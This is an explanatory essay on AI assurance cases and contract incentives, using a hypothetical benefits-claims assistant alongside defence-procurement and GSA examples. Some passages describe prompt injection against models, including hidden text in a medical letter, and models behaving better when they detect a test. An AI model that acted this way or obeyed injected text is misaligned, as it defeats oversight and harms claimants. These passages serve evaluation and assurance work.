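People who build a case for their own system tend to notice the evidence that supports it. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for doubts as deliberately as safety engineers search for hazards. They call a doubt that could overturn the argument a defeater. One kind weakens the link between the evidence and the claim, as when the supplier tested only typed applications but a fifth of claimants write by hand. Another contradicts the claim outright. For example, the agency's helpline may have heard from 40 people whose valid claims the assistant closed last month. The developer must either show that the doubt is mistaken or change the system or the argument to address it. Some doubts will always remain, but someone should have examined and accepted each one.

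In one example, an analyst infers that a system is reliable from a report that it "passed N tests". But almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures are ignored. The analyst therefore uses a stricter statement, that the system handled N demands in succession without failure and had no other failures. A benefits supplier could make the same mistake by repeating its test until it got a clean run, so its log has to include the abandoned runs.

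Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they suggest divides the difference between these two probabilities by their sum. The score is near 1 for evidence that strongly supports the claim, near 0 for evidence that is about equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose one assistant fails once in 10,000 cases and another fails once in 500. The better assistant has a 97 percent chance of completing 300 trials without failure, and the worse one has a 55 percent chance, so a clean run of 300 scores only 0.28. For 3,000 trials, the chances are 74 percent and about 0.25 percent, and a clean run scores 0.99. A supplier that advertises 300 flawless trials has therefore shown very little. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question informally instead of calculating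 a score, which is sensible because the probabilities are often guesses.

They also suggest that a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. This team has the easier job, since one strong defeater is enough. The team's usefulness depends partly on who employs it, because a supplier has little reason to hire people who are good at refuting claims about its product.

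Small doubts about each sub-claim add up. If the agency is 95 percent sure of each of the six sub-claims, and they are independent, it can be only about 74 percent sure that all six are true. If they are not independent, that figure could be as low as 70 percent. To be about 94 percent sure overall, the agency would have to be 99 percent sure of each sub-claim. A 99 percent bound takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, and the other five sub-claims would need stronger evidence too.

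### When test results stop applying

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent the cases the assistant will handle in use. If the supplier produced 3,000 test claims by rewording 300 real ones, the trials may not be independent, because the ten versions of each claim may succeed or fail together. The bound could then be closer to one in 100 than one in 1,000.

The claimants can also change. The government might extend the benefit to people with a condition that seldom appeared in the sample, or claimants might start using chatbots to write their applications. The agency could learn little from the old results about how the assistant handles these applications.

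Deliberate attacks break the inference in a different way, because an attacker looks for the rare input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, described prompt injection, in which attackers write inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. In developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have worked about 7 percent of the time, so a single test would usually have found nothing wrong. Most people who attack a benefits assistant will probably want it to pass a false claim, but someone with a grudge could try to get another person's valid claim closed.

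Updates are a more routine problem. The assistant may run on another company's language model, and Lee and colleagues warned that such models can change outside the control of the firm that built the product, sometimes without notice. The supplier can rerun its 3,000 test claims automatically after each update. But if the supplier keeps adjusting the assistant to fix the failures it finds, the assistant will gradually fit those claims, and the results will make it look better than it is. A fresh set would avoid this, but if two caseworkers each spend 20 minutes on every claim, 3,000 claims take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

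A model may also notice signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor, so overseers may find it harder to notice this difference in behavior. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a clean result is about equally likely whether or not the model behaves well in ordinary use. Such evidence scores near zero on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, and more trials of the same kind don't improve it.

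The risk that a system may behave differently when it detects a test matters most for claims about deliberate misbehaviour, such as sabotage. An assistant that sorts old benefit claims has fewer signs of a test to detect and no obvious reason to behave differently. The agency can still check by running the assistant on live claims for a few months while caseworkers continue to make every decision, so that nobody loses money when it makes a mistake. Caseworkers then re-examine a random sample of the claims it would have closed. Sampling only these claims is efficient because they include every wrong closure. If a third of applications are invalid and the assistant would have closed nearly all of them, about 1,500 re-examined closures without a mistake would be enough to support the limit of one in 1,000.

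### Making cases practical

No agency could realistically redo all this work by hand whenever the assistant changed. The National Academies committee set three conditions for making assurance cases practical.

Developers should rely first on evidence that machines produce and check, especially for the parts of a system that change often, and save arguments written by people for the overall design, which seldom changes. At the agency, a computer can confirm the version and repeat the tests after every update, while people need to argue only once that the separate rule protects terminally ill claimants. But a computer can't supply the correct answers when the caseworkers' judgement is the standard, so the agency can only partly meet this condition.

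The committee also wanted developers to write arguments that others could reuse. A hypervisor, for example, is software that keeps programs on a shared computer apart. Once someone has carefully shown what kind of separation a particular hypervisor provides, developers of other systems should be able to reuse that argument unchanged. The supplier could use it to show that other programs cannot interfere with the assistant. There would be little reusable evidence about the language model's judgement, because a model that reads tax returns well may still misread medical letters.

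Finally, developers need ways to combine different kinds of evidence. In the committee's example, engineers have proved one component correct, a hypervisor separates it from the rest, and only testing supports the other components. The committee did not know how to work out the overall risk of such a system and called for advances in both theory and practice. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods of calculating confidence in assurance cases. When they altered the examples that the methods' inventors had used, every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby think that multiplying confidences is safe when the sub-claims are independent and strictly imply the top claim. Few arguments about an AI system meet those conditions, so the agency should treat its 74 percent as a rough guide.

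### Who uses safety cases, and whether they work

Developers in nuclear power, aviation and defence have used safety cases for years, and new UN rules will require them from manufacturers of driverless vehicles. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked in the US defence department's AI office, proposed a process based on claims for military AI in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Every system would have the same top claim, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" for as long as it is in use. For the benefits agency, this claim would cover both the wrong closures and the assistant's usefulness.

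A development team would first define the claims and plan the evidence. It would then test and improve the system until the designated reviewers accepted the case. Once the system was in service, the team would monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appeared. Kapusta and colleagues left the choice of test methods to the developers.

Kapusta and colleagues wanted one argument to replace the reviews that different offices now conduct separately. Security testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither may notice that an altered sensor image could make the robot move dangerously. A single argument would also save developers from repeating tests and reports for each office. But Kapusta and colleagues set no level of acceptable risk, so a programme that is behind schedule could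 choose a lenient limit and then meet it. They also acknowledged that programmes would need more detail to apply the framework.

The leading AI companies started with safety frameworks, company-wide policies for testing models and reducing their risks. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A safety case concerns a single system. Buhl and colleagues argued that it must show that the developer followed its framework and explain why following it makes the system safe enough. They reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already interested in safety cases in 2024.

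In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protections against misuse after release. A safety case could cite these safeguards as evidence, but it would also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

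There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce harm. Buhl and colleagues found that practitioners mostly consider them effective and that they are a recognised best practice in the UK. They also cited critics who say that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Some accepted cases have preceded disasters. The practitioners' opinion deserves some weight, but they seldom see what would have happened without a safety case. In industries where accidents are rare, properly comparing outcomes with and without safety cases could take decades. A benefits agency could do this much sooner, because wrongly closed claims start turning up in appeals within months.

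## How can a contract reward evidence of low risk?

After the benefits agency accepts the supplier's assurance case, it must still decide what to pay for. It could pay a fixed price regardless of how the assistant performs, or make part of the price depend on evidence that the assistant rarely closes valid claims. Either way, it must first choose a type of contract, which determines who pays if the engineers want to run another test or change the system.

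### Who pays for the next test

Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer pays the supplier's allowable costs, such as labour and materials, plus a fee. The US government uses fixed prices when it can estimate the costs well enough and reimbursement when it can't, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Oversight of Cost-Plus-Award-Fee Contracts* (2024). Reimbursement gives the supplier little or no reason to keep costs down, and the buyer has to pay even if the contract ends before the work is finished.

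If the supplier's engineers want to spend another $200,000 testing the assistant on handwritten letters, a fixed-price contract takes the money out of the supplier's profit unless it already provided for the test. Under reimbursement the agency pays, so the supplier has no financial reason to skip the test, or to stop testing once the tests stop revealing anything new. Some contracts fall in between. *Defense Contracting* (2017), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a job with a target cost of $100 and a target profit of $10, where the two sides split any saving or overrun equally until the price reaches a ceiling. On those terms, the extra tests would cost the supplier $100,000.

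The type of contract also affects how easily the system can change. The National Academies committee observed that a buyer with a fixed-price contract has a very strong motive to avoid any change to the specification. If a trial shows that the assistant misreads letters in Polish, and the specification doesn't mention Polish, the agency has to negotiate an amendment before it can insist on a repair. Reimbursing the supplier's costs makes changes easier, but the buyer takes on more financial risk and usually more risk of delay.

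The committee therefore considered fixed prices inconsistent with the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, a purchasing route for software that developers release in stages and revise. But it expected a fixed price to work well for an interface within a well-defined architecture, and thought reimbursing costs could make more sense for an application that depends on users' feedback. The benefits assistant is more like that kind of application, at least until it has handled real claims for a while.

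Some defence programmes go further and buy only contractors' working hours. The Air Force's Kessel Run software unit and the Navy's submarine software programmes hire contractors' staff and assign them to teams as needed. Officials can add a test whenever they want, but they also have to choose the right tasks and notice problems early. The committee thought this had worked in the programmes it heard about. It warned that "other transaction" agreements, which free suppliers from many of the usual purchasing regulations, need clear accountability, and it suggested requiring an assurance case.

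### What defence contracts pay for

The committee concluded that the Pentagon's purchasing methods reward only timely delivery and performance, and found "no measurable, meaningful incentives" for assurance. Competition ends when the Pentagon signs the contract. Officers change posts so often that the manager who started a programme has usually moved on several times before anyone has to account for the result. Software is a small part of the cost of many weapons, so improving it is a low priority. Contractors can also charge extra for repairing vulnerabilities, so a flaw in their own code may bring them more work.

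Assurance regularly gets the attention of top executives at leading commercial firms because a serious failure can drive away the firm's customers. But committee members from the defence industry, and experts who briefed them, said that a security vulnerability would have no perceptible effect on a defence contractor's market position.

This diagnosis rests on briefings and the committee members' experience, and the committee said that "hard data on this subject are scarce". People who have worked under these contracts can describe well what the contracts reward, but they are less able to say how much safer the software would be under different terms, because that would require comparing similar systems bought in different ways.

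Incentives don't explain every failure either. The Army's artillery control software has over eight million lines of code, and the Army has spent more than $100 million trying to modernise it, with few tangible results. The committee attributed this to choosing contractors for their technical skills without enough regard to whether they understood artillery, and a bonus for secure code would not have given them that understanding.

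### Terms that carry a reward or penalty

An **award fee** depends on the buyer's judgement. A board of officials reviews the supplier's work, typically twice a year, and recommends how much of the available money to pay. An **incentive fee** depends on a formula written into the contract, like the equal split in GAO's example. An award fee suits work that is hard to score by formula, such as how thoroughly the supplier has searched for doubts about its own safety case. But officials who work with a supplier every day may find it awkward to give that supplier a low rating.

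A **service-level agreement**, like those Amazon offers its cloud customers, can also cover repairs. The committee recommended that defence software contracts cover support for the system's expected lifetime and include service levels for fixing vulnerabilities. It also wanted DARPA to try out such agreements for different classes of software. The time a supplier takes to fix a known flaw is easy to measure, but a supplier can meet a deadline with a hasty repair, and the deadline doesn't reward it for code that needed no repair.

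A **duty to fix flaws at its own cost** gives a supplier more reason to prevent them. The committee wanted the Pentagon to include these repairs in the original contract price. The buyer then pays for them in advance, but a supplier that expects few flaws can bid lower. However, the supplier loses money on every flaw that is found, so it has less reason to look for them. The agency could hire its own testers to look for flaws instead.

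A **warranty** is a promise that a product will meet a stated condition for a certain time, with a remedy if it doesn't. The committee's recommendations on incentives do not mention warranties by name, although the duty to fix flaws works much like one. Suppose the agency receives 20,000 valid claims a year and the supplier promises $10,000 for each one the assistant wrongly closes. The warranty would cost the supplier about $200,000 a year if the assistant fails once in 1,000 cases, but only about $20,000 if it fails once in 10,000. A supplier that knows its assistant is good can therefore offer the warranty cheaply, so its willingness to offer one is some evidence that the assistant is reliable. The warranty works less well if many claimants never appeal, because the supplier then pays only for the mistakes that somebody notices, and it is no use against a disaster that would bankrupt the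 supplier.

The committee's most unusual proposal was a **revenue share**. It asked the Pentagon to find ways of paying a platform's developer a percentage of what other contractors earn from components that run on it. Apple similarly benefits from making its phones a good platform for other firms' apps, because it earns money from their sales. Those contractors would presumably prefer a reliable platform, so the developer would gain by providing one. This rewards low risk only indirectly, since contractors may also choose a platform because it is popular or because they have no alternative.

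### A bonus for 3,000 clean cases

Now suppose the agency offers a bonus. Caseworkers will audit 3,000 valid claims drawn at random, and the agency will pay if the assistant wrongly closed none of them. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 5 percent chance of earning the bonus, as the earlier calculation showed. One that fails once in 10,000 cases has about a 74 percent chance, so its supplier loses the bonus about one time in four through bad luck.

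The supplier will raise its price to account for the risk of not earning the bonus. For the bonus to be worth $1 million on average, it has to ask for $1.35 million. The agency can change the odds by auditing more cases or allowing a failure. The table assumes that the supplier always wants the same average bonus and that each audit takes 40 minutes of caseworkers' time, which costs $40.

| Cases audited | Failures allowed | Chance of bonus if it fails 1 in 1,000 | Chance of bonus if it fails 1 in 10,000 | Bonus needed | Cost of audit |
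|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 74% | $1.35 million | $120,000 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 0.2% | 55% | $1.82 million | $240,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 20% | 96% | $1.04 million | $120,000 |
| 4,740 | 1 | 5% | 92% | $1.09 million | $190,000 |
| 6,300 | 2 | 5% | 97% | $1.03 million | $252,000 |

Doubling the number of cases audited while still allowing no failures almost rules out paying a bonus for the poor assistant, but it gives the good assistant's supplier little better than an even chance of earning one. If the agency instead allows one failure in 3,000 cases, that supplier is fairly sure of the bonus, but the agency has a one-in-five chance of paying it for the poor assistant, which fails ten times as often. The agency has to both allow a failure and audit more cases to reduce the supplier's risk without increasing its own. Auditing 4,740 cases costs about $70,000 more than auditing 3,000.

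Whether that is worth the money depends on the supplier. A large company with many such contracts can value the bonus at its average of $1 million and ignore the luck. A small one that borrowed to improve its assistant might go bankrupt without the bonus, so it will raise its price to cover the risk or pay an insurer to take it. If the longer audit reduces that increase by more than $70,000, the agency saves money.

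The bonus also has to raise the supplier's average payment by more than the improvement costs. With 3,000 cases and no failures allowed, replacing the poor assistant with the good one raises that payment by about $930,000. Allowing one failure reduces the gain to about $790,000, because the poor assistant would also earn the bonus fairly often. If the improvement costs $900,000, the supplier profits from it only when no failures are allowed.

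A sliding scale avoids the all-or-nothing result. The agency could set a bonus and deduct $350,000 for each wrongful closure among the 3,000 cases. On average, the supplier of a good assistant would lose $105,000 and the supplier of a poor one $1.05 million, so the reward for improvement is about the same as before. But the income of the good assistant's supplier would vary only about a third as much. The agency would need to cap the deductions, because a poor assistant could easily make six wrongful closures. With $350,000 at stake on each case, the supplier would also contest the caseworkers' decisions, so the contract should say in advance who settles disputes.

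The contract should also cover updates. If every new version restarts the count, the supplier may delay a security update until it has collected the bonus. If updates don't affect the count, the agency may pay for the record of a version it no longer uses. One compromise is to allow urgent security fixes without restarting the count, but rerun a fixed set of test claims after each one.

### What a bonus draws effort away from

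An assistant that closed almost nothing would also earn the bonus, so the agency should pay for correctly closing invalid applications too. Protection against attackers is harder to reward because an audit of ordinary applications barely tests whether hidden text in a medical letter can trick the assistant. The bonus therefore gives the supplier a reason to move engineers away from that problem.

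In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who can pay only for results that it can measure, often imprecisely. If the tasks compete for the same effort, paying more for one reduces the effort the worker puts into the others.

The simplest version has two tasks, one of which the buyer cannot measure at all, and a supplier that does not mind risk. The best rate of pay for the measured task is then

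*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value to the buyer of a little more work on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of a little more work on the unmeasured one, and *k* is the amount of unmeasured work the supplier gives up for each unit of measured work it adds.

Suppose another month's work on wrongful closures is worth $50,000 to the agency and another month's work on security is worth $80,000. If each extra month on closures takes half a month from security (*k* = 0.5), the agency should pay $50,000 − 0.5 × $80,000, or $10,000 a month. If it takes a whole month, the result is minus $30,000, and the agency is better off offering no bonus. The rate falls further if the supplier dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, as it is when the agency audits only 3,000 cases. But if *k* is negative, for example because better logging helps with both problems, the agency should pay more than $50,000.

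Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat payment can be best, even for a supplier that doesn't mind risk, if the unmeasured work is essential and the supplier can switch freely between it and the measured work. Their model assumes that the supplier would do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, perhaps from professional pride.

The buyer has several standard remedies. It can offer a smaller bonus. It can measure the neglected task, for instance by hiring attackers and paying the supplier according to how often the attacks fail. It can give the tasks to different people, with a bonus for the team that reduces wrongful closures and a fixed fee for the security team. Or it can require a minimum level of security work before paying any bonus, which brings a process requirement back into a contract that pays for results. For the benefits agency, this requirement is probably the easiest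 remedy to add, but the agency would learn more by hiring attackers.

The National Academies committee paid little attention to this problem. It reported with approval that commercial providers rank teams and penalise those whose code is consistently faulty. These rankings may well improve the code, but a team could also raise its rank by avoiding difficult work or recording fewer of its own bugs.

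Even when the buyer can measure every task, it may set the wrong rewards and penalties. Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engine for the F-35 fighter, could earn fees for passing quality tests and keeping assembly time down, and lost money for late delivery. In 2024 it delivered all 123 engines late, by an average of 155 days, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Over three production lots, the company lost more than $10 million for lateness but still earned tens of millions in fees for doing well on the other measures.

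### What the Pentagon got for its fees

The longest record of buyers trying to pay for good performance comes from US defence purchasing. It mostly concerns the cost, schedule and performance of weapons rather than the assurance of software, so it is better evidence about how officials run bonuses than about how bonuses affect safety.

For GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), auditors randomly sampled 93 of the 597 large award-fee and incentive-fee contracts active between 1999 and 2003, interviewed the officials in charge, and compared the payments with the results. They estimated that the median award-fee contract had paid 90 percent of the available fee, and that the Pentagon had paid about $8 billion in award fees in all, regardless of outcomes. Contractors got more than 70 percent of the available fee in about nine out of ten review periods.

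About half of the award-fee contracts gave contractors a second chance at money they had failed to earn, worth an estimated $669 million. Many also paid a large part of the fee for work that was merely "satisfactory", although the fee was supposed to encourage excellence. Four troubled programmes had paid their main contractors $1.7 billion in award fees:

| Programme | Development cost above original plan | Share of available award fee paid |
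|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter (F-35) | 30% | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | 99.5% | 74% |

The F-35's figure was 100 percent because its programme office put all unearned fees into a reserve that the contractor could still earn later.

One cause was the choice of criteria. On a Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on things like the contractor's responsiveness, the quality of its proposals and whether its paperwork arrived on time. A buyer of AI could make the same mistake by basing payment on whether a safety case is punctual and well presented.

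The Missile Defense Agency did better at withholding money. After its Airborne Laser programme paid 95 percent of the available fee despite delays and rising costs, the agency tied the next $73.6 million to a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the date and received none of it. For another missile defence system, the agency promised $25 million if one of the first two test flights succeeded and required the contractor to give back $15 million for a miss. A nuclear missile programme could take back fees if defects appeared later. That term would suit AI contracts, since many failures appear only after the buyer has paid.

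Linking the Airborne Laser contractor's fee to an outcome protected the government from paying for a failure, but the contractor still failed. Formula-based fees had a mixed record too. Contractors exceeded or expected to exceed the target price on about half of the 27 incentive-fee contracts GAO examined. GAO also cited research going back to the 1960s that found such fees ineffective at controlling costs, partly because contractors may care more about winning the next contract than about a slightly larger profit on the current one.

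Officials running the contracts thought the fees had improved performance in an estimated 77 percent of cases, often because the contractor's managers had become more attentive. They may have been right, because some programmes could have gone even worse without a fee. GAO had no similar contracts without fees for comparison, and it acknowledged that many programmes started with immature technology and unrealistic plans. Its strongest evidence is that payments hardly varied with results, since a contractor that expects nearly all of the money either way has little reason to try harder.

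Practice then improved in some respects. In 2009 GAO estimated that limiting second chances could save more than $450 million. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the Pentagon's spending on contracts with award fees fell from about $34 billion in 2010 to less than $10 billion in 2015, as officials turned to formula-based fees. In its 2017 audit, GAO found no second chances and no fees for unsatisfactory work in nine award-fee contracts and orders. Costs were on course to be below target in 15 of the 21 incentive-fee cases it could assess. The audit's sample was too small and selective to represent all defence contracts.

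One contract in that audit, for support of Navy software already in use, came close to paying for software assurance. The contractor's control of costs determined the size of the incentive payment, and its performance on four other measures determined how much of that it received. System availability and a reduction in defects each counted for 30 percent, and prompt handling of security problems and timely monthly releases each counted for 20 percent. The contractor scored 76 percent overall and lost about $65,000, mainly because the system was less available during maintenance. Costs were 5.1 percent below target, and officials were satisfied. A buyer can therefore include defects and security in a payment formula, but GAO could not isolate the effect of any single incentive. A count of known defects is also weak evidence about undiscovered ones.

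The Pentagon still could not tell whether its incentives worked. It had stopped collecting data on large ones in 2015 because the work was burdensome and nobody used the results. In 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed 27 contracts and found that officials had generally justified the award fees but had broken contract management rules on 21 of them. The Pentagon also had no reliable totals for the number of such contracts or the fees it paid.

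The latest follow-up, GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), concerns formula-based fees for keeping the aircraft ready to fly. From 2020 to 2023, the programme office paid Lockheed Martin more than $114 million in these fees, out of about $269 million available. Readiness did not improve, and the share of time the aircraft could perform all of their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 percent in 2025.

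GAO found that the contracts set targets well below what the military services required. The two sides also met every quarter to adjust the measured rates for problems outside the contractor's control, such as delays caused by the services. The adjustments appeared to follow the contract, but in 19 of 39 review periods they moved the contractor into a higher payment band. It received more than $55 million for readiness, when the unadjusted rates would have earned it an estimated $30 million. An AI supplier could ask for similar adjustments for poor scans, unusual claimants or careless caseworkers. Some of these requests would be fair, so the agency should list the acceptable excuses before the audit and state its targets after allowing for them.

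The current contract, which runs to 2028, instead rewards the contractor for supplying spare parts. Officials argued that the contractor has more control over parts than over readiness, which also depends on the military services. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, this is an advantage because luck affects the measure less. But the contractor also plans and manages much of the maintenance, and that work now earns no fee. GAO recommended that the Pentagon improve how it uses incentives in future, perhaps by adding penalties, raising the thresholds or dropping the incentives altogether.

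### What US agencies ask of AI suppliers

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, wrote a standard contract clause for AI in 2026. Under the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers were to insert the clause in all contracts for AI capabilities. After companies objected, GSA published a substantially revised version in June that focused on large language models.

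The June version applied whenever such a model processed government data, with exceptions for some embedded commercial products and incidental uses. According to PubK Group, it gave the government ownership of its data and custom developments, and barred suppliers from using the data to train models or for other commercial purposes. Suppliers also had to restrict access to the data, manage the risk of foreign control, report incidents within 72 hours and pass the relevant duties on to their subcontractors.

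GSA issued the clause at the end of September, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October and included some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Under a provision highlighted in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a supplier that plans to replace a model must give notice, and the agency gets access to the successor and can run its own tests.

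A supplier can comply with most of these terms by handling data in a certain way or sending a notice on time, even if its model gives poor answers. The 72-hour rule produces some information about results, but only after something has gone wrong. The right to test a new model, by contrast, lets the buyer gather evidence about the system itself. The benefits agency could use it to run its 3,000 test claims on the new version before any claimant depended on it.

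None of these terms sets an acceptable failure rate or pays more for a safer model. A single clause could hardly do this for every agency, because an error that is tolerable in a tool that summarises meetings may be intolerable in one that decides benefits. Each agency has to add its own threshold and reward. GSA's clause makes that easier by securing access for tests, which an agency might struggle to negotiate on its own.

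### Buyers with little bargaining power

Even GSA had to soften its clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, limited what a supplier might owe when a system is shut down, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending a contract over it. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had objections in August, including a concern that the clause might exclude open-source AI.

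The F-35 office spends far more on one product than most agencies spend on AI, yet its officials told GAO that the targets were low partly because the contractor had a lot of leverage in negotiations. A buyer's power depends largely on whether it could use another supplier, and the Pentagon has no other company ready to take over the F-35.

A town council buying a chatbot subscription usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, and no large AI company will negotiate a $1 million bonus with it. Zava advised private buyers to copy the structure of GSA's clause without assuming they have GSA's power, and to prioritize rights that let them run tests. Advance notice and a few weeks' access to both the old and the new model place little burden on a supplier. The council can then run the tests itself and switch if the new model does worse.

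Testing before signing, while suppliers are still competing, also helps. If the council tries two assistants on the same claims and buys the better one, the sale rewards the better supplier without a bonus clause. A small council may not have 3,000 suitable claims, but ten councils could each audit 300 and share the results, provided they all use the same version of the assistant with the same settings. If no claim fails, they can conclude that the failure rate across the ten is probably below one in 1,000. A council whose claimants differ from the others' would know much less about its own rate.

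Once a small buyer has signed a contract, it influences the supplier mainly through the decision to renew. The National Academies committee argued that markets improve faster when customers make purchasing decisions often, and the research GAO cited suggests that the prospect of future work can motivate a contractor more than a fee. A one-year contract with published test results may therefore serve the council better than a five-year contract with a small bonus, but only if the council is able to leave. If it cannot export its records, or no other assistant is ready to take over, the supplier knows that the council will probably renew whatever the tests show.

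## What can reward evidence outside a contract?

A small town council cannot offer an AI supplier much of a bonus for good evidence, but others can reward it in different ways. A reviewer can approve the supplier's updates sooner, a legislature can protect it from lawsuits, an insurer can charge it less, and customers can choose it for its reputation. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the resulting harm often falls on someone other than whoever granted the reward.

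### Faster reviews inside a company

Google's cloud services used to have different code for deciding who may see or change what. Even slight differences could create a vulnerability, so the security team wrote a common library and verified its behaviour as far as it could. As described earlier, product teams got quicker reviews for using this library.

A team that used the library was following a prescribed practice, but correct use was also evidence about the product because the security team had already studied the library. Reviewers could therefore skip questions they had already answered for all teams. A team with a good reason to write its own code still faced the delay. Google also bore the risk that a flaw in the library would appear at once in every service that used it.

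The National Academies committee learned of the scheme from a presentation and gave no figures for its effect, but reported that similar schemes had worked elsewhere. It expected them to work best for simple functions. Many teams can share a library that only encrypts and decrypts data, but a complete protocol for secure connections also involves logging, error handling and key management, so a team will eventually need something the library lacks. An AI developer could use the same approach to control which files an AI agent may open, but not for the model's reading of a medical letter, because nobody has a verified library for that.

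Evidence can help developers work faster even when no reviewer offers a quicker review in return. Amazon's cloud business runs the code that authorises customers' requests more than a billion times a second, so every change to it is risky. In 2024 the company replaced that code with a version its engineers had proved correct against a precise specification. They can prove that each edited version still meets the specification, so they release changes sooner. Advocates of such proofs had long struggled to persuade product managers because nobody could quantify the extra assurance. At Amazon and Microsoft they succeeded by arguing that proofs would let teams move faster.

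### Releasing updates without a new approval

US defence teams can earn a larger reward, a continuous authorization to operate, which lets them release updates as they are ready without seeking a new approval each time. A first ordinary authorization takes 6 to 36 months, and getting and keeping one can add more than $1.5 million to a system's costs, according to ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) set out the conditions for continuous authorization, and its *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* added detail.

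The team must already hold an ordinary authorization, with no security findings rated "High" or "Very High". It must then show that it monitors its security controls continuously, on a dashboard officials can see, with automatic alerts when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold. It must also show that it can respond to an attack as it happens. The 2022 memo states that scanning for flaws and patching them is not enough, and the criteria require outside testers to try every year to break in.

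Finally, the team has to build its software on an approved platform and keep a list of every component. When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the team can look up which of its products contain it. Assessors examine the platform, the team's procedures and its staff's training, and the department's chief information security officer makes the decision.

The authorization has no expiry date, but the officer can revoke it after a security incident or poor monitoring results, or if the department becomes less willing to accept risk. The team can then return to its ordinary authorization, so it works more slowly but can keep the system running. This makes revocation a more believable threat, since few officials would shut down a warship's software to punish a careless team.

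Software often runs outside the environment where the team built it. The Navy's Forge unit, for example, writes software for ships that have their own authorizations, and the two sides must agree on how to deliver updates and return results. FedTech (2025) reported that the Army office that equips soldiers has used continuous authorization for the battlefield software in its Nett Warrior programme.

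The military accepts the risk that a faulty update will reach a ship without an official examining it. In return, repairs arrive sooner, which matters because leaving a known flaw in place for months while a fix awaits approval is also dangerous.

Most of this evidence concerns attackers and security controls. A retrained model could pass every security scan and still give worse answers than the old one, so an AI version of the scheme would also need tests of the model. The benefits agency from the earlier examples could let its supplier release updates without a full review as long as each one passes a stored set of test claims and the assistant passes a fresh audit every few months. If the assistant failed, the supplier would go back to full reviews.

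The Pentagon's rules are still changing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate* described a planned fast-track process that would use AI tools to shorten approvals. Aquia, a company that sells services in this field, says in its blog post *An Overview of the Department of War's New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* that a newer set of security rules also aims for continuous authorization.

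### Protection from lawsuits

A safe harbour reduces or removes a company's liability if the company meets a stated condition. The person harmed bears the risk, because a company whose defence succeeds does not have to compensate her.

Ohio's law, described earlier, rewards a company for following a recognised cybersecurity framework, but it covers only certain claims that poor security led to a data breach.

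The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation itself, for instance through user feedback or adversarial testing. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

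Texas comes closer than Ohio to rewarding evidence, because testing produces evidence about the system. But the company earns the defence by finding a fault and doesn't have to show how often the system fails. If it relies on internal review, the defence again depends on following a framework.

Under an early version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury could use the certification as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Whether the scheme would reward evidence about the model depends on what each body demands, since one might require test results and another might accept a well-written risk policy.

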